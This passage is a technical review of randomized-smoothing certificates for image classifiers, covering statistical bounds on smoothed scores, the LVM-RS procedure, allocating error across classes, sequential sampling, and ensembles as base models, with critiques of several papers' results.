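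Although the average is exact, the published radius is not guaranteed. Kao and colleagues search numerically for a feature vector at which the two leading classes tie, and use the distance to it as the radius. A certificate requires the nearest tie, so if the search stops at a more distant one, the radius is too large. There is also no proof that the features have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, can double the constant. A ResNet-110 has 54 skip connections, so this argument proves only a bound of 2⁵⁴. Their certified accuracy stays below the accuracy under a standard attack, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it would under a stronger one. This report therefore calls the result an estimated certificate, even though the algorithm returns the same radius every time.

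The polynomial could support a real guarantee if it were applied to the difference between the scores of classes A and B. Its slope along feature j is a weighted average of n times the differences between neighbouring grid values, so the slope's magnitude is at most M_j, which is n times the largest absolute difference. Dividing the polynomial's value B(x) by √(M₁² + … + M_d²) gives a valid radius against class B in feature space, and the smallest such radius over all rival classes is valid for the prediction. The radius would also hold for the image if the feature extractor were made of properly 1-Lipschitz layers.

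On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the method classified 87.4% of clean images correctly and took 6.48 seconds per certificate, compared with 15 seconds for CERTIFY. The averaging itself seems to have contributed little there, since the network's accuracy under attack was 63.6% without it and 62.6% to 63.2% with it, for every n from 1 to 7. On MNIST, n = 3 raised accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 61.3% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but n = 1 reduced clean accuracy from 98.5% to 57.1%.

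The 2026 methods that avoid most of the sampling for general networks do not give exact certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calibrates a fast substitute to approximate a certificate that takes more compute, and controls how often the substitute wrongly accepts an input on average.

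## How variance and margin limit a radius estimated from samples

When the smoothed scores cannot be computed exactly, a certificate depends on both the true smoothed score p_A and the error in estimating it from n noisy copies. The network, the simplex map and the noise level determine p_A. A higher p_A increases the radius that the true score would give, whereas a lower variance only brings the certified radius closer to that value.

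With hard votes, estimation error usually reduces the radius only slightly. The table gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the radius CERTIFY typically returns from 100,000 copies at α = 0.001.

| True p_A | Radius from the true score | Typical certified radius | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.241σ | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.674σ | 0.661σ | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.282σ | 1.265σ | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 2.290σ | 1.6% |
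| 0.999 | 3.090σ | 3.00σ | 3% |
| 1 | unlimited | 3.81σ | unlimited |

Removing sampling error while leaving p_A unchanged would therefore add only a few percent to most radii. The gain would be larger for scores very close to 1 or for small samples. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of copies, so with 10,000 copies it reduces the radius at p_A = 0.75 by about 6%.

### Why a Lipschitz score varies little under noise

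Let h be the weight of one class, with Lipschitz constant L. Two independent noise vectors in d dimensions are typically σ√(2d) apart, so a simple argument bounds the variance of h under noise by dσ²L². For a CIFAR-10 image d is 3,072, which makes this bound useless. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality removes the factor d:

Var[ h(x + ε) ] ≤ σ² · E[ ‖∇h(x + ε)‖² ] ≤ σ²L².

The proof uses a second noise vector ε_ρ whose coordinates have correlation ρ with those of ε. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the average of h(x + ε)·h(x + ε_ρ) rises from the square of the mean of h to the mean of h², an increase equal to the variance. Its rate of increase is σ² times the average of ∇h(x + ε)·∇h(x + ε_ρ), which is at most σ²·E‖∇h‖² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the variance is also at most σ²·E‖∇h‖². A linear score with slope L reaches this bound, because only the component of the noise along its gradient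 changes it, giving a variance of σ²L².

A weight between 0 and 1 never has a variance above ¼, so σ²L² is informative only if Lσ is below ½. At Lσ = 0.40, where the erf bound gains most, σ²L² limits the variance to 0.16. For the noise-trained ResNet-110 networks, the estimated constants put Lσ between 3 and 10, so the limit is between 9 and 100 and is uninformative. The true variance can still be small, because the middle expression of the inequality contains the average squared slope, not the steepest one. Delattre and colleagues (2023) cite the inequality as a reason to prefer smooth scores, but they measure the variance from the sample.

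### From low variance to a narrow interval

For soft scores, which Clopper and Pearson's bound does not cover, Levine and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the sample mean. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the subtracted amount is 0.0059, however little the scores vary. Even if every noisy copy scored exactly 1, the radius could not exceed 2.52σ.

If the variance V were known, Bernstein's inequality would do better. Its correction is √(2V·log(1/α)/n) + log(1/α)/(3n), and the first term vanishes as V approaches zero. Since V is unknown, Delattre and colleagues use an empirical version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, which replaces V with the sample variance S:

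correction = √( 2S·log(2/α)/n ) + 7·log(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

Half of α covers the risk of underestimating the variance. With probability at least 1 − α/2, the true standard deviation exceeds √S by at most √(2·log(2/α)/(n − 1)). Substituting this bound into the first term of Bernstein's inequality adds about 2·log(2/α)/(n − 1). Adding this coefficient of 2 to the original 1/3 gives the 7/3 in the last term, so six sevenths of that term comes from having to estimate the variance.

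That term does not shrink with the variance, so it limits the radius when all scores equal 1:

| Noisy copies | Clopper–Pearson, unanimous vote | Empirical Bernstein, all scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | p_A ≥ 0.99931, radius 3.20σ | p_A ≥ 0.99823, radius 2.92σ |
| 100,000 | p_A ≥ 0.99993, radius 3.81σ | p_A ≥ 0.99982, radius 3.57σ |

Empirical Bernstein gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding, but even at zero variance it is looser than the Clopper-Pearson bound on vote counts. It would need about 257,000 copies to reach a radius of 3.81σ. At a mean score of 0.9, votes have a variance of 0.09, and a soft score needs a variance of about 0.05 or less for its empirical Bernstein interval to be as narrow as the Clopper-Pearson interval for votes.

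To avoid this penalty for soft scores, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) proposes replacing empirical Bernstein bounds with bounds based on betting. A gambler bets on each score at odds that would be fair if the true mean were m. The method rejects m if the gambler's capital grows by a factor of 1/α, because in a fair game this happens with probability at most α. If all n scores are 1, a gambler who stakes everything multiplies the capital by 1/m each time. This rules out every m below α^(1/n), which is exactly the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. That gambler would lose everything on a single score of 0, so practical strategies stake less and give slightly looser bounds.

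If a network's score is certified to be L-Lipschitz, its average over n noisy copies exceeds its true mean by more than σL√(2·log(1/α)/n) with probability at most α. This correction is 2σL times Hoeffding's, so it too helps only if σL is below ½. Delattre and colleagues mention an inequality of this type but reject it because L is hard to compute and may greatly overstate the variance.

### Hardmax, softmax and sparsemax

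The simplex map affects both the variance and the true score. Among weights between 0 and 1 with a given mean p, hard votes have the largest variance, p(1 − p). For example, if a class's weight stays close to ½ on every copy, falling slightly above it as often as below, its variance is tiny. Hardmax turns the same weights into zeros and ones, which raises the variance to ¼.

In return, hardmax gives the largest gap between the classes on each copy. Softmax compresses the gaps, and sparsemax usually lies between the two. The temperature T adjusts the compression. The table shows the gap between the top two classes for raw scores of 2, 1.2 and 0.

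| Temperature | Hardmax | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, softmax and sparsemax both become hardmax. At high temperatures the weights are nearly equal, which reduces both the variance and the margin.

Hardmax produces a larger gap between classes than softmax on each copy, but not always a larger gap on average. Suppose class A leads class B by 3 in raw score on 60% of the copies, and B leads by 0.2 on the other 40%. Hardmax gives A an average score of 0.60 and a radius of 0.25σ. Softmax at T = 1 treats B's narrow wins as near-ties, which raises A's average to 0.75 and its radius to 0.68σ. If A instead leads by 0.2 on 90% of the copies and B leads by 3 on the other 10%, hardmax gives A an average of 0.90 and a radius of 1.28σ, whereas softmax produces a tie.

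Variance contributes little to either result. In the first example, softmax reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.06, but with 100,000 copies the sampling loss falls only from about 0.012σ to 0.010σ. Nearly all of the 0.43σ gain comes from the higher true score. Changing the map defines a different smoothed classifier, which may be more or less robust or may predict another class.

### The LVM-RS procedure

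Delattre and colleagues choose the map separately for every image. They call their procedure Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing, or LVM-RS:

1. Run the network on a first sample of noisy copies and store the raw scores.
2. Apply hardmax, softmax and sparsemax to the stored scores at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50.
3. For each combination, correct the average class weights with the empirical Bernstein bound and compute the two-class probit radius.
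4. Keep the map and temperature with the largest corrected radius.
5. Run the network on a fresh sample, apply only the chosen map, and return the leading class and its corrected radius.

As in CERTIFY, the fresh sample is essential because the first sample is used for selection, here to choose the best of 150 combinations. The final step tests only the chosen map, so α does not have to cover the other 149. Trying all the combinations adds little time because the network runs only once per noisy copy. The average time per image rose from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet.

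The certificate does not cover the LVM-RS procedure as a whole, a limitation similar to the problem with input-dependent noise. It guarantees only that the smoothed classifier with the map chosen at x gives the same answer throughout the ball. At a perturbed input x + δ, LVM-RS chooses the map again and may pick a different one.

A small example shows that the prediction can change. Suppose A leads by 3 on 40% of the copies and B leads by 1 on the other 60%. Hardmax gives B a score of 0.60. Sparsemax at T = 3 gives A a weight of 1 on the copies it wins and ⅓ on those it loses, for an average of 0.40 + 0.60/3 = 0.60. B therefore has a radius of 0.25σ under hardmax, and A has the same radius under sparsemax. A tiny change in the input can switch the map that is chosen, and therefore the predicted class. Both radii are correct for their own classifiers, but neither is guaranteed to hold for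 a user who runs LVM-RS afresh on each input. Choosing one map per noise level on separate images, before any testing, would remove the problem.

### Gains over the denoising baseline

The baseline in the main experiments is a system Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, in which a diffusion model denoises each noisy copy and a vision transformer classifies the result by hard vote. LVM-RS uses the same networks without retraining. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy, in percent, over noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, at α = 0.001. Each CIFAR-10 certificate used 100,000 samples and each ImageNet certificate used 10,000.

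| Radius | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, LVM-RS | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.72 | 88.49 | 79.88 | 80.66 |
| 0.25 | 74.41 | 76.21 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| 0.75 | 40.96 | 43.76 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| 1.5 | – | – | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| 2.0 | – | – | 25.53 | 27.43 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 14.01 | 14.31 |

The gains are between 0 and 3 percentage points, though they can be much larger at a fixed noise level. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, LVM-RS raised certified accuracy from 50.43% to 55.48% with σ = 0.5, and from 33.08% to 43.19% with σ = 1. These larger gains hardly affect the best results, because weaker noise gives higher certified accuracy at that radius. With an older ImageNet network from Salman and colleagues, the gain at radius 0.5 was 1 percentage point.

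Lower variance cannot explain a gain of 10 points. With 100,000 samples, the error in p_A is at most about half a percentage point, so removing it would affect only the few images near the threshold. The improvement must come from the maps, which change the true scores, or from the radius formula. LVM-RS uses the two-class radius, with separate bounds on p_A and p_B, whereas CERTIFY uses the one-class radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It is unclear from the description which radius the baseline uses.

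Several results suggest that the formula accounts for much of the gain if the baseline uses the one-class radius. The improvements are largest at high noise and small radii, where votes spread over many classes and the top class often gets less than half. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) compared the formulas on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 with the same hard votes. Switching to the two-class radius raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 without changing the map or reducing the variance.

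Delattre and colleagues also compare the formulas on a subset of ImageNet images, using empirical Bernstein bounds. The two radii were equal at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5 the two-class radius was more than twice as large, and at σ = 0.6 the one-class radius was zero. Only this trend is usable, because the printed values are not credible as radii. For example, one value is 5.89 at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 samples, where the bound allows at most 0.73. Running the baseline's hard votes through the two-class formula would separate the effect of the maps from that of the formula.

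### Splitting the allowed error between classes

The two-class radius requires a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, but nobody knows in advance which class is the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues (2025) argue that every class therefore needs its own interval, with an allowed error of α/c for c classes. This Bonferroni correction keeps the probability that at least one interval fails to at most α, however the intervals depend on one another. For ImageNet, it allows each interval an error of one in a million, which makes all the intervals wider.

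The class-partitioning method reduces the number of confidence intervals by merging unlikely classes. It uses a first sample of 100 copies to pick the leader and the second-placed class, and puts all other classes into one group. As long as this group has more votes than the second-placed class, the method keeps moving the group's most popular member into a separate class. It then draws a fresh sample and divides α by the number of groups, counting the leader as one. The upper bound for the merged group is valid for each of its members, since none can be more probable than the whole group.

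For example, suppose the first sample gives 45 votes to the leader, 20 to the second class, 12 and 8 to the next two, and 15 to all the others. The merged group starts with 35 votes. Separating the class with 12 leaves 23, and separating the class with 8 leaves 15, which is fewer than 20. There are now five groups, so each interval gets α/5 instead of α/1000.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 10,000 samples, the method usually ended with three to five groups. At low noise, where one class dominates, it did about as well as the one-class radius, which assigns all of α to p_A. At high noise, it matched the full Bonferroni correction. At intermediate noise, it did better than both. The benefit was slightly larger on ImageNet, which has more classes.

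The paper also argues that two earlier works allocate α wrongly. The first, *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023), uses the limited range of pixel values to derive larger ℓ1 certificates. The second is Voráček's 2024 paper. According to Delattre and colleagues, giving α/2 to each of the two bounds is not enough. Their counterexample computes the probability that a set of intervals all hold for a multinomial distribution, the distribution of vote counts over several classes. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, this probability can fall below 1 − α.

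Voráček's appendix predates the criticism but contains an answer to it. The bound uses the rival class with the most votes in the sample. That class may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high.

This argument is correct if the leading class is chosen from a separate first sample, as in CERTIFY and class partitioning. The true runner-up is then one fixed, though unknown, class, and its upper bound falls below its true probability p_B with probability at most α/2. Otherwise, the highest upper bound among all rivals is at least p_B. The lower bound on p_A also fails with probability at most α/2, so the radius is wrong with probability at most α, for any number of classes.

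The counterexample concerns a stricter condition than a valid radius requires. Suppose the leading class has probability 0.5 and ten rival classes have 0.05 each. With an allowed error of 0.05% per interval, the chance that at least one rival's interval fails is about 0.5%, which exceeds α = 0.1%. So the intervals do not all hold with the required probability, as Delattre and colleagues say. But the certificate uses the highest of the ten upper bounds, which is below 0.05 only if all ten fail.

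Class partitioning is therefore valid but unnecessary for hard votes. On the same sample, it never gives a larger radius than a plain split into α/2 and α/2, because it uses wider intervals and may count several rivals as one, but the difference is small. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes in the same shares as the example above, the radius would be 0.147 with the full correction for 1,000 classes, 0.155 with class partitioning and 0.157 with the plain split, while the one-class method would abstain.

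The same reasoning applies to LVM-RS. As printed, the algorithm uses the full α for each class. If the first sample also determined the predicted class, the total error would be at most 2α, or 0.2% in the experiments. Replacing α with α/2 would restore the stated guarantee and widen the intervals by only about 5%.

Liang tries to avoid the split by estimating the margin directly. For each noisy copy, the method subtracts the largest rival weight from A's weight, then bounds the average difference with a single interval. This is safe for the linear radius because the average of the largest rival weight is at least as large as the largest average rival weight. With hard votes, however, the difference is 1 when A wins and −1 otherwise, so the method reproduces the one-class bound p_B ≤ 1 − p_A.

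For the probit radius, the printed method applies Φ⁻¹ to each weight and then averages the results, but the proof requires averaging the weights first. Suppose there are two classes, and class A has weight 0.5 on half of the copies and 0.999 on the rest. The valid radius is 0.67σ, but averaging after applying Φ⁻¹ gives 1.55σ. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial to keep the values finite, but this does not correct the order of the two operations.

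Liang's results for hard votes also look too good. The standard bound certifies 58.2% of images at a radius of 2.5 and none at 3.0, so the limit for unanimous votes lies between those radii. The new method certifies 53.8% at every listed radius from 3.0 to 4.5. A better split of α can raise the limit by only about a tenth, so the certificates at 4.5 cannot be valid if both methods used the same number of votes.

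### Drawing only as many samples as needed

Voráček shows that even the Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider than necessary. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the interval's actual error rate is usually below α, and it is zero for any p_A above α^(1/n). Adding a random number W, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, makes the error rate exactly α, and no valid interval for vote counts does better. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and W = 0.5, this raises the limit on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If W is below α, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, but this happens so rarely that the guarantee still holds.

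Stopping early saves more samples. Many applications only require knowing whether an image is certifiable at one radius, and a clear case doesn't need 100,000 copies. Voráček decides when to stop using confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, except with probability α. Repeatedly checking an ordinary interval and stopping when it looks favourable would invalidate the guarantee, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

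One construction computes a new interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and allows the k-th interval an error of α/(k(k + 1)), so the total is at most α even if sampling never stops. The other uses the betting argument described above. In a fair game, the probability that the gambler's capital ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, so it is safe to check after every copy.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. A staged procedure by Horváth and colleagues, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. With a retrained network, the savings were proportionally smaller, from 4,150 to 2,206 copies at radius 0.5 and from 4,760 to 3,932 at radius 2. Horváth and colleagues also reduce the variance by averaging several networks.

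## Ensembles as base models for smoothing

An ensemble combines several networks trained for the same task. Horváth and colleagues average the raw scores of networks that differ only in their random training seed, and pass the average to CERTIFY as a single base classifier. The probit radius holds for any base classifier, so the certificate needs no new proof. The gain in radius depends on how much averaging raises p_A, the leading class's true vote share.

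### The variance model

For an image x with leading class A, let z be a network's raw-score margin between A and one rival class on a noisy copy of x. Horváth and colleagues write z as a mean over all the networks that the training procedure could have produced, plus two random deviations. The training part comes from the network's random seed, and the noise part comes from the noise ε added to x. They assume that the two parts are independent and that the noise part averages to zero.

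Take k networks whose deviations each have variance v, with correlation ζ between any two networks. The average of the k deviations has variance

(1/k²) · ( k·v + k(k−1)·ζ·v ) = v · (1 + ζ(k−1))/k.

The formula applies to each part with its own ζ, and the mean margin does not change. For 50 ResNet-20 networks trained with σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0 for the training part and 0.82 for the noise part. With k = 10, the factors are

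- (1 + 0 × 9)/10 = 0.1 for the training part, and
- (1 + 0.82 × 9)/10 ≈ 0.84 for the noise part.

An ensemble of ten networks therefore removes 90% of the variance due to training but only 16% of the variance due to noise. The factor never falls below ζ, so adding more networks could remove at most another 2% of the noise variance.

The reduction equals (1 − ζ)(1 − 1/k), so for any ζ, three networks give two thirds of the largest possible reduction, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The measured gains follow this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.434 for one ResNet-20 and 0.486, 0.500, 0.510 and 0.517 for ensembles of 3, 5, 10 and 50 networks. Three networks gave 63% of the gain that fifty gave, five gave 80% and ten gave 92%.

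### More votes for the leading class

Suppose there are two classes, and the margin z has mean 1 and two Gaussian parts, each with variance 1. Class A wins a vote whenever z is positive, which has probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. An ensemble of ten networks reduces the variance from 2 to 0.94, which raises the probability to 0.85 and the probit radius from 0.71σ to 1.03σ. Drawing more noisy copies of the input for one network would only estimate the 0.76 more precisely.

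Horváth and colleagues fitted the model to one CIFAR-10 image and computed the expected radius from 1,000 noisy copies. Going from one network to fifty raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies with the single network raised it by 28%.

The 191% figure overstates the gain over an already trained network. The model calculates the vote share for "one network" by averaging over seeds as well as noise, as if each noisy copy went to a newly trained network. A real network has one seed, so its training part is the same for every noisy copy. In the two-class example, its radius is σ times its own mean margin, or zero if that margin is negative. This radius averages 1.08σ over seeds, compared with 1.09σ for ensembles of ten, so almost none of the apparent gain remains.

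With more than two classes, averaging over seeds does help, because the strongest rival class can differ from seed to seed. Suppose A has a raw score of 1 in two networks. B scores 0.8 and C scores 0 in the first network, while B scores 0 and C scores 0.8 in the second. A leads by only 0.2 in each network, but B and C both average 0.4 across the two, so A leads by 0.6 in the averaged scores.

Comparisons between trained networks are the better evidence. The average radius of single ResNet-20 networks had a mean of 0.435 and a standard deviation of 0.005 over 50 seeds. Ten ensembles of five networks had a mean of 0.499, a gain of 15% over single networks. The ensemble of all fifty networks gained 19%.

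The model fits the measured scores very well at σ = 0.25 but less closely at σ = 1, because strong noise also shifts a network's average score. If the average network misclassifies an image, an ensemble's lower variance gives the wrong class even more votes.

### Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Horváth and colleagues tested three training methods. The first only adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalises a network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of an image. SmoothAdv is an adversarial training method from Salman and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracies in percent for 500 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The networks are ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 at σ = 1 for ImageNet.

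| Dataset | Training | Networks | Average radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
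| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 1 | 0.875 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 3 | 0.968 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 1 | 1.022 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 3 | 1.108 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 1 | 1.011 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 33.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 3 | 1.065 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 |

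On CIFAR-10, ensembling raises the average radius by 21% for noise-only training, 7% for consistency training and 3% for SmoothAdv. The stronger methods already make each network steadier under noise, so averaging improves them less. A single network with consistency training has a larger average radius than an ensemble of ten noise-only networks, and takes about twice as long to train as one noise-only network.

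How the scores are combined matters little. At σ = 0.25 with noise-only training, averaging raw scores gave an average radius of 0.541, averaging after softmax gave 0.540, and giving each network one vote gave 0.529. Ensembles also help when their members share a classifier and differ only in the denoiser. Placing four different denoisers in front of one ordinary ResNet-110 raised the average radius from 0.378 for the best single denoiser to 0.445.

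Ten networks take ten times as much compute to run as one, so a fair comparison uses a million noisy copies for the single network. With noise-only training, the single network then reaches an average radius of 0.552, still far below the ensemble's 0.648. With consistency training the two nearly tie, at 0.752 and 0.756. This near-tie is due to the metric, because a million copies raise the sampling limit from 1.9 to 2.2 and so let the single network certify 14.6% of images at radius 2, where the ensemble can certify none. The ensemble certifies more images at every listed radius up to 1.75, with 26.2% against 23.0% at radius 1.5. On ImageNet, tripling the copies for one consistency-trained network raised its average radius from 1.022 to 1.060, while three networks reached 1.108.

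An ensemble of small networks can also replace a large one. Under noise-only training, three ResNet-20 networks did better than one ResNet-110 with 47% of its parameters. Under consistency training, it took five ResNet-20 networks to do better, with 79% of the ResNet-110's parameters.

### Which gains survive the criticism of the average radius

Sun and colleagues showed that a training method can easily raise the average certified radius without improving the classifier overall. They made three changes to noise-only training. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the network often misclassified under noise. They then trained more often on the remaining images with larger estimated radii. Finally, they replaced noise vectors with others of the same length that fooled the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, these changes raised the average radius from 0.534 to 0.844, above the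 0.815 of the best earlier method in their comparison, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 51.5% to 42.0%.

They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A instead. If one model has more images with p_A of at least p than another model does, for every p between 0.5 and 1, it is better whatever the number of samples. At a fixed noise level, this is nearly the same as comparing certified accuracy at every radius, because each p corresponds to the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

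Many of the ensemble gains pass this test at the radii that Horváth and colleagues list. On CIFAR-10, they tested ensembles of ten ResNet-110 networks with three training methods at three noise levels. In six of the nine cases, the ensemble had higher certified accuracy than the single network at every radius within the sampling limit. These were all three noise levels for noise-only training, σ = 0.25 and 0.5 for consistency training, and σ = 0.25 for SmoothAdv. In the other three, the ensemble was better at some radii and worse at others, by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four images out of 500. On ImageNet, the noise-only and consistency ensembles were better at every radius. The SmoothAdv ensemble lost 2 points on clean images and 2.6 at radius 0.5, because its members had trained against attacks of different strengths and the weakest member classified only 32% of clean images correctly.

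Sun and colleagues also suggest picking the best noise level separately for each radius. Applied to the same ResNet-110 results, with a free choice of training method too, this gives the following certified accuracies in percent:

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 77.6 | 57.2 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
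| Best ensemble of ten | 83.4 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 |

By this measure ensembles add 2 to 6 points at most radii up to 1.5 and next to nothing from 2 onwards.

### Adaptive sampling and K-consensus voting

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41.2 hours with ten. Horváth and colleagues cut this cost in two ways.

Adaptive sampling fixes a target radius r in advance and draws fresh noisy copies in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage:

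1. If the lower bound on p_A is high enough for radius r, the method certifies the image and stops.
2. If an upper bound on p_A shows that r is out of reach, it gives up.
3. Otherwise it moves on to the next stage, and abstains if there is none.

Each of the four stages gets a quarter of α, and the last uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the smaller share. Giving up too early can lose a certificate but cannot create a false one.

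The savings depend on the target radius. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires p_A ≥ 0.841. A unanimous vote among 100 noisy copies already gives a lower bound of 0.920, so easy images finish in the first stage. A radius of 0.75 requires p_A ≥ 0.99865, and even 1,000 unanimous votes are too few to establish that.

K-consensus voting reduces the number of networks that process each noisy copy of the input. It ranks the networks by their accuracy on separate noisy images and runs the best K first. If these agree, it returns their average; otherwise, it runs the rest. With K = 5 out of ten consistency-trained networks, 74% of copies needed only five networks, certification took 37% less time, and the average radius stayed at 0.583. With K = 2, certification was 3.25 times as fast and the average radius fell to 0.576, still above the 0.546 of a single network.

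The certificate remains valid because the rule is part of the base classifier, which still gives a fixed answer for each noisy copy. Switching between classifiers certified separately is riskier. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) concerns ensembles that return the answer of the first network able to certify its own prediction. As in Jeong and Shin's cascade of noise levels, that network's certificate alone does not cover the whole system.

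Together the two techniques made certification of the ten-network ensemble 67 times as fast at radius 0.25 and 10 times as fast at radius 0.75. Certifying the ensemble then takes no longer than certifying one network with the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling also works for a single network, which is then about five times as fast to certify as the ensemble at both radii. Voráček's betting method, which needs fewer copies than the stages of adaptive sampling, would speed up certification of both the ensemble and the single network.

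### Diverse gradients

The correlation of 0.82 limits how much noise variance an ensemble can remove. For small noise, a raw margin is nearly linear around x, so ε shifts it by the dot product of ε and the margin's gradient. The correlation between two networks' noise parts is therefore the cosine of the angle between their gradients, and 0.82 corresponds to about 35 degrees. Averaging networks averages their gradients, which partly cancel if they point in different directions. An ensemble thus reduces the slope of the margin while keeping its mean height, which increases the linear radius.

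Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions of this kind. Let M be the ensemble's average margin over a rival at x, let G be the gradient of that margin, and suppose that the gradient of each class score changes by at most β per unit of distance. Over a distance r, the margin can fall by at most ‖G‖r + βr². The ensemble's prediction is therefore stable within r if, for every rival,

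‖G‖ ≤ M/r − βr.

Moving straight against the gradient lowers the margin by at least ‖G‖r − βr², so stability also requires

‖G‖ ≤ M/r + βr.

Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble, but their theorem proves less than this. Its necessary condition and its sufficient condition coincide only if β = 0, and short gradients satisfy both just as well as diverse ones.

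Ordinary networks have no useful bound on β, but Yang and colleagues prove that averaging class weights over Gaussian noise gives β ≤ 2/σ². Even with this bound, both conditions are weak. Since M is at most 1, the sufficient condition cannot certify any radius above 0.71σ, whereas the probit radius can reach 3.8σ under sampling. The necessary condition always holds when M exceeds 0.08, because the slope of a smoothed margin is at most 0.80/σ. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem only to design a training method, and they certify the ensemble in the usual way, by smoothing it as a whole.

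Their method, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT), adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy image correctly. One is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other grows as their margins shrink. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for three ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Base model | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
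| Noise only, single | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise only, average of three | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise only, average of three with DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv, single | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv, average of three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| SmoothAdv, average of three with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

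Yang and colleagues call the gain from plain averaging negligible and usually under 2%. But their CIFAR-10 results for noise-only training show gains of about 6 points at radii 0.5 and 1, in line with the results of Horváth and colleagues.

DRT improves on plain averaging at every radius on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. With noise-only training on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones: clean accuracy fell from 58.2% to 52.2%, while certified accuracy at radius 3 rose from 14.4% to 18.4%. The gains do not prove that diversity is the cause, because the gradient penalty also favors a small gradient in each network, and the margin penalty would help a single network as well.

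### Weighted and mixed ensembles

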